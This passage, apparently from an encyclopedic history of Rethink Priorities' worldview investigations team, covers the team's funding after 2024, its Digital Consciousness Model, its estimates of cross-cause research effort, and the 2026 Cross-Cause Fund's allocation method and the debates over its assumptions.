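In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller fields, which received less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not enter new ones by default. Alexander Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, said that its staff had hoped to explore a new field, research on whether digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious) could matter morally, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The timing was bad for the team, which was about to start modelling the probability that such systems are conscious.

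Good Ventures also stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. That funding had paid for much of RP's recent research. An RP staff member reported this later in the year in the EA Forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The same person thought RP had also lost "significant funding for digital sentience", but called the estimate speculative and gave no figure. RP had raised some money to replace it, but without long-term commitments.

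Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, explained in the discussion below Berger's post that every field took some of his limited energy, however small the sums. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without becoming convinced that it should get money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. RP had been making the case for invertebrates since its earliest research, and Moskovitz was probably one of the most important people for it to persuade.

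The team turned to other donors. In November 2024 it published *Worldview Investigations Team Research Agendas* (Rethink Priorities, 2024), which set out three agendas and invited prospective donors to discuss what the team should work on first. In the third agenda, the team proposed to extend its models and study how worldviews might bargain with one another. For example, a worldview concerned with global catastrophes might borrow money from one concerned with global health to deal with an urgent risk, and repay it later.

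It also offered to say which moral theories donors should believe, and how confidently. The team had avoided this until then, although the Moral Parliament Tool needs those levels of confidence to produce a recommendation. Donors without firm views would probably find this the most useful project on the list, but it would also be the easiest to dispute.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $166,000 for the team's general support, about a fifth of what the team spent that year. The fund organises panels of evaluators who advise the investor Jaan Tallinn on his giving. The three evaluators on its Freedom Track recommended the whole amount, and the six on the Main Track recommended nothing.

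On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to consider grants for work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a large change because it was already also directing money from other donors.

The team's finances were still tight. On September 30, 2025, it had $445,000 in restricted funds, and RP expected it to spend about $825,000 over the year. At that rate, the money would last about six and a half months without new income, while RP aims for twelve months in every area. RP estimated that the team could use another $2.0 million by the end of 2026.

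Even so, the team had held its size better than the rest of RP. With a proportional share of RP's core operations added, its 2025 cost was about $1.24 million, compared with about $1.25 million in 2023. Over the same period, RP's core budget fell from about $11.4 million to $5.75 million, and the team's share rose from about a ninth to more than a fifth. Part of that fall is because the later figure excludes the AI policy institute, which was about to become independent. The two years' accounts may differ in other ways too, so the comparison is approximate.

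### A new chief executive and a new director

Wildeford stepped down as joint chief executive to concentrate on AI projects at RP, while continuing to advise the policy institute, and Davis became sole chief executive. The change took place in 2024 or at the very beginning of 2025, since RP described 2025 as Davis's first full year in sole charge. RP attributed the change to opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. It probably made little difference to the worldview team's day-to-day management, because the team had reported to Davis before.

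The team's leadership also changed. David Moss had joined the team by August 2024 and was its director by November 2025, when Rethink Priorities also listed him among its behavioural scientists. Fischer, who had led the team at its launch, was a senior research manager at RP in May 2024 and a senior researcher by November 2025. The team had six members in both June 2023 and November 2025, and its membership differed between those dates only in that Moss had joined and Bernard had left.

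## Digital minds, a second research group and the Cross-Cause Fund, 2025 to 2026

The team's work on digital minds extended RP's oldest question, which beings can feel, from animals to machines. In its August 2024 question session, RP announced that the team would spend the coming months on a model of the probability that digital systems are conscious. In November 2025, Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) still listed the model, named the Digital Consciousness Model, as forthcoming. A centre at New York University had hosted a workshop to inform the model, with experts from major AI companies, universities and research non-profits.

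The methods RP had used for crabs do not carry over easily to AI systems. A language model learns from human writing how people describe pain, so it can produce convincing descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Theories of consciousness also disagree about whether the right kind of information processing is enough or a living body is required.

The Digital Consciousness Model combines rival theories of consciousness into one estimate, so its users do not have to rely on a single theory. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the probability of consciousness under each theory by one's confidence in that theory and add up the results. For example, someone might be 60% confident in a theory that gives a chatbot a 20% chance of being conscious, and 40% confident in one that gives it no chance. The combined estimate would be 12%. This estimate depends heavily on the 60%, and no experiment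 has settled which theory is right, so it is more informative to see how the estimate changes with the user's confidence in each theory than to see a single figure.

RP planned to continue this research in 2026 through a new AI Cognition Initiative, which would also begin a technical project on AI systems' attitudes to risk. CURVE had examined how cautious donors should be, and the same question arises for AI systems that act on people's behalf. An AI system that manages a charity's budget may have to choose between a safe project and a riskier one that could do more good, and its users may not know which it tends to choose. RP also listed a benchmark of these attitudes, along with digital consciousness, among the worldview team's priorities for 2026, so the team's plans overlapped with the initiative's.

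### Counting the people who compare causes

RP also tried to measure how much of EA's research resembled the team's. In 2025 its researchers distinguished three types of prioritization:

- Cause prioritization ranks whole fields, such as global health and animal welfare.
- Within-cause prioritization ranks projects inside one field, such as bed nets and malaria vaccines.
- Cross-cause prioritization ranks projects from different fields directly, such as bed nets and campaigns for cage-free eggs.

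They then estimated how many FTE ten EA organisations devoted to each type, mostly from staff numbers and judgments about how people spent their time. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, had 39 researchers, all counted as within-cause. The worldview team had 4.9 FTE, 3 on cross-cause work and 1.9 on cause prioritization. Together, the ten organisations had about 198 FTE on within-cause work, 20 on cause prioritization and just under 4 on cross-cause work. Rethink Priorities bases its statement that only 2% of EA's prioritization effort in 2025 was cross-cause on these estimates.

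By this count, the team did about three-quarters of all the cross-cause work. Some of the classifications are debatable. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had spent about one of its five FTE on comparisons across causes, but RP counted all five as within-cause because 80,000 Hours had just decided to concentrate on AI. Counting that one FTE as cross-cause would raise the cross-cause total by a quarter and still leave it close to 2%.

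It is harder to say whether 2% is too little. RP's researchers thought EA might be "radically misallocating" its effort, though they did not claim to know the right balance. A low share is partly to be expected, because people who compare causes can reuse specialists' existing estimates. For example, anyone comparing malaria nets with something else can use the work of GiveWell's 39 researchers.

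RP's plans for 2026 included a second group for research of this kind, the Interdisciplinary Research Hub, which was to provide flexible research capacity across RP's cause areas. Its first tasks were to be preparing RP to advise on new philanthropic money entering EA and helping with monitoring and evaluation. On paper, the worldview team had a standing research agenda while the hub would take up whatever was most pressing, but the division is less clear in practice. On its donation page, RP describes the worldview team and an Interdisciplinary Research Team, apparently the hub under a new name, as groups set up for the same hard questions, including how to compare species and how to combine moral views. Both groups worked on RP's next big project.

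### How the Cross-Cause Fund divides money

In May 2026 RP launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to other funds. The team's earlier tools left the hardest choices to users, but a fund has to make those choices, including how much confidence to place in each moral theory. In 2024 the team had only offered to work that out. One commenter looked up the default settings and reported that they placed 60% confidence in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally.

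At launch, the model covered eight funds and measured results differently in each cause area.

| Cause area | Funds | Unit of results |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | GiveWell All Grants Fund; Lead Exposure Action Fund | Years of life saved, years of disability or illness averted, and doublings of a person's income for a year |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund; The Navigation Fund's general farm animal fund and its cage-free fund | Years of suffering avoided, by species |
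| Global catastrophic risks | Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and for frontier AI; Sentinel Bio | Expected years of life saved by preventing catastrophes |

RP first estimated what an extra dollar would achieve in each fund and how quickly that would decline as the fund received more. It arranged the estimates in a grid of six periods by eight attitudes to risk. The periods run from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years. For one attitude RP used the average result, while for others it gave less weight to the most optimistic outcomes or extra weight to the chance of doing harm.

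Judgments about how much a hen matters compared with a person enter only after the grid, in the second step, when the model scores every fund under 14 worldviews. Each worldview has its own moral weights, a weight for each time period, an attitude to risk and a discount for the chance that an AI catastrophe will cut other projects' benefits short.

Suppose a fund will avert 800 years of chicken suffering in the first five years and 400 in the next five. Under one worldview, a year of chicken suffering counts as a tenth of a year of human life, and the second period gets half weight. The weighted total is 800 plus 200, or 1,000 years, so the fund scores 100. If the worldview also includes a 20% AI discount, which doesn't reduce the score of an AI safety fund, the chicken fund's score falls to 80. At the 40% that RP used, it falls to 60.

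In the third step, the model turns the 14 sets of scores into a budget. RP was unsure how to combine worldviews that disagree, so it used nine methods. RP's *Methodology* gives two examples. One, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each worldview's score by the confidence placed in it and adds up the results. A worldview on which preventing extinction has astronomical value can then decide the whole budget, even if RP thinks it unlikely to be true. The other, Nash bargaining, picks the split with the highest product of gains across worldviews. A product is zero if any of its factors is zero, so this method favours splits from which every worldview gains something.

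Each method allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the model lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because their best opportunities are now paid for. RP then averages the allocations, weighted by its confidence in each method. For example, if RP had 60% confidence in a method that gave global health 50% of the money and 40% confidence in one that gave it 30%, global health would get 42%.

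### The recommended split and the first $700,000

Commenters said that 46% of the money at launch was to go to animal welfare, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Another reader objected that animals were getting about 2.5 times as much as people, and that AI risk was getting about a third of the total. If these figures describe the same split, global health received a little under a fifth and catastrophic risks a little over a third.

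Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons for the large share for animals: they are very numerous, some projects help many of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Animal funds did not receive all the money, partly because health funds can absorb more before their returns fall. RP was less sure how to divide the money for catastrophic risks. The fund's home page, *Cross-Cause Fund*, warns that this part of the split depends on very uncertain assumptions about how much danger AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons pose.

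Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that RP distributed more than $700,000 in the first round, following the split it recommended at the time. At a 46% share, animal welfare would have received about $320,000.

The first round, at $700,000, was smaller than a single $2 million step in the model. The case for spreading money widely rests partly on diminishing returns, and that amount will hardly exhaust the best opportunities in any of these funds. RP's answer is that each gift is part of the giving of a "megadonor" with enough money to exhaust them. That makes sense if donors give much more money on the same advice. Otherwise, a donor who accepts the model's scores might do better to give to fewer funds, although moral uncertainty would still be a reason to spread the money.

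### Which assumptions matter

Commenting on the launch post, one reader doubted that ordinary animal projects deserved 46% when AI might soon transform the world. Davis replied that the 40% discount was meant to cover that possibility too. He had chosen the figure himself after informally asking several people who work on AI or cause prioritisation, and he hoped to replace it with a formal survey or expert panel. The team had promised in 2023 to survey informed people about such inputs.

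According to Davis, raising the discount to 90% moved little extra money to AI safety and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applied to work on pathogens and nuclear weapons. An AI fund may do badly under a worldview that is averse to long shots, however much the model discounts other funds.

The weight given to the distant future matters far more. Duffy said that almost any weight on results after 500 years gives the funds for catastrophic risks enormous positive or negative scores. RP limited this effect by giving 30% of the total credence to five worldviews that ignore everything beyond 100 years. The estimates also assume a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is high now but will fall if humanity survives this period. Duffy acknowledged that the risk might never fall, or might rise and fall repeatedly. If it stays high, preventing one catastrophe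 is worth much less, because another will probably follow.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter, argued that RP was inconsistent about uncertainty. Better conditions for hens change how much feed they need, and so how much land farmers cultivate. Grilo estimated that the effect on ants and termites in the soil could be much larger than the benefit to the hens, and could be good or bad. He asked why RP would model the world 500 years from now but not this effect. Duffy replied that researchers already have frameworks for valuing a lower risk of extinction and broadly agree that lowering it is good, whereas nobody has a comparable framework for soil animals or knows the direction of the effect. That is a good reason to leave soil animals out of a first version, but it does not show that the effect is small. Grilo's objection is strongest against worldviews that are averse to doing harm.

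Donors can try other assumptions in Donor Compass, a short quiz based on the same model. One user, commenting on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, found the quiz's question about AI baffling. The user could work out what 0% and 100% meant but not 20% or 50%, and the results came with no explanation of how the answers led to them. The quiz also has an advanced mode, which the user thought only specialists could follow.

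### The dispute over the researchers' backgrounds

On May 22, 2026, in the discussion of Rethink Priorities' launch post, Nick Laing wrote that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. He had asked the chatbot Claude to rank the researchers' interests based on their earlier work. By his account, half of them had been strong advocates for animals, two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He praised the work but thought that a model with so many subjective choices needed a more balanced team, especially now that it directed donors' money.

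Davis replied the same day that he considered no EA organisation, including RP, unbiased on this question, and that RP published its assumptions for this reason. He said that the people Laing had listed were not the principal contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck had led the project and had started in EA as a global health researcher, and Davis had chosen the methods for combining worldviews himself. He asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong.

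Laing felt misled because the fund's website had sent him to the worldview team's page when he looked for the people responsible. He also thought RP had a greater duty to be balanced because no other group was doing this work. Davis answered that RP heard complaints from every side: some people in catastrophic risk found it too friendly to animals, while some in animal welfare and some in global health thought it favoured the other two areas. He added that the team had worked less on global health because the field had fewer large intellectual gaps.

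Davis is right that a mistaken input would be better evidence of bias than a researcher's CV. But critics need to know which inputs most affect the result, and some of the important ones relate closely to Laing's concern. RP warns that small changes in the moral weights of invertebrates can substantially change the share for animals, and the model's approach to those weights is based on the worldview team's research. Davis's answer also shows how much depended on him, since he had chosen both the aggregation methods and the AI discount.

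RP disclosed that Coefficient Giving had both given it grants and commissioned research from it. GiveWell had also commissioned research, while The Navigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund had made grants to RP. Of the organisations behind the eight funds, only Sentinel Bio is clearly absent from that list. RP said that it analysed the funds independently and that nobody outside RP had helped to choose them.

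Grilo later made the kind of specific criticism Davis had asked for. Below the post in which Rethink Priorities announced the first distribution, he asked how it had estimated the number of hens that a dollar spent on cage-free campaigns helps. Duffy explained that she had combined two figures for The Humane League, an animal charity:

- Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews such charities, estimated 2 to 44 hens per dollar.
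- The charity itself reported 2 hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied this by 6 to 15, because the charity had not counted the effect of bringing reforms forward, and then cut the result by 70%, because new money probably achieves less than past spending did.

Giving the two figures equal weight produced about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Duffy found that RP had published the upper limit as 22 by mistake, and corrected it. Grilo added that the first figure probably needed a discount for new money too. Halving it, for example, would reduce the combined estimate to under 7. Publishing the inputs had worked as Davis hoped because a reader checked them.

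### The position at the end of 2026

By November 2026 Rethink Priorities had changed much of the model, which now used six methods for combining worldviews instead of nine. Rethink Priorities replaced the single AI discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective, and handled extinction risk separately. The model also distinguished between effects that fade over time and effects that nobody can confidently call good or bad. Duffy had written in May that the original time discounts did not separate doubt about whether effects are good or bad from the moral view that future people matter less.

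The model now also separates the probability that an animal matters morally from how much it matters if it does, which brings it closer to CURVE. A 50% chance that a chicken feels as much pain as a person, and otherwise none, has the same expected value as a certainty that it feels half as much. Only the first involves risk, and the model can now account for that difference under a risk-averse worldview.

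The worldview team is no longer solely responsible for cross-cause work. A project team drawn mostly from the two research groups runs the Cross-Cause Fund, RP's other departments advise on their own fields, and the chief executive has set some of the most debatable inputs. The worldview team still does much of the underlying research. In May, Davis described the team's record as four large projects, on moral weight, risk, tools for comparing causes and digital minds.

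The fund does not pay for any of this research, which relies on donations, and RP charges no fee for managing the fund. The team sought $2 million for 2026, more than the $1.785 million sought for global health and slightly less than the $2.185 million for animal welfare. Longterm Wiki, an online database, records a grant of up to $1.5 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025, but the grant was for RP's global health team.

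RP was considering adding climate change and the protection of democracy to the fund, and perhaps digital minds later. In May, it had promised to publish a detailed analysis of how sensitive the split is to each assumption. In November, the fund's website still listed the analysis as coming soon.
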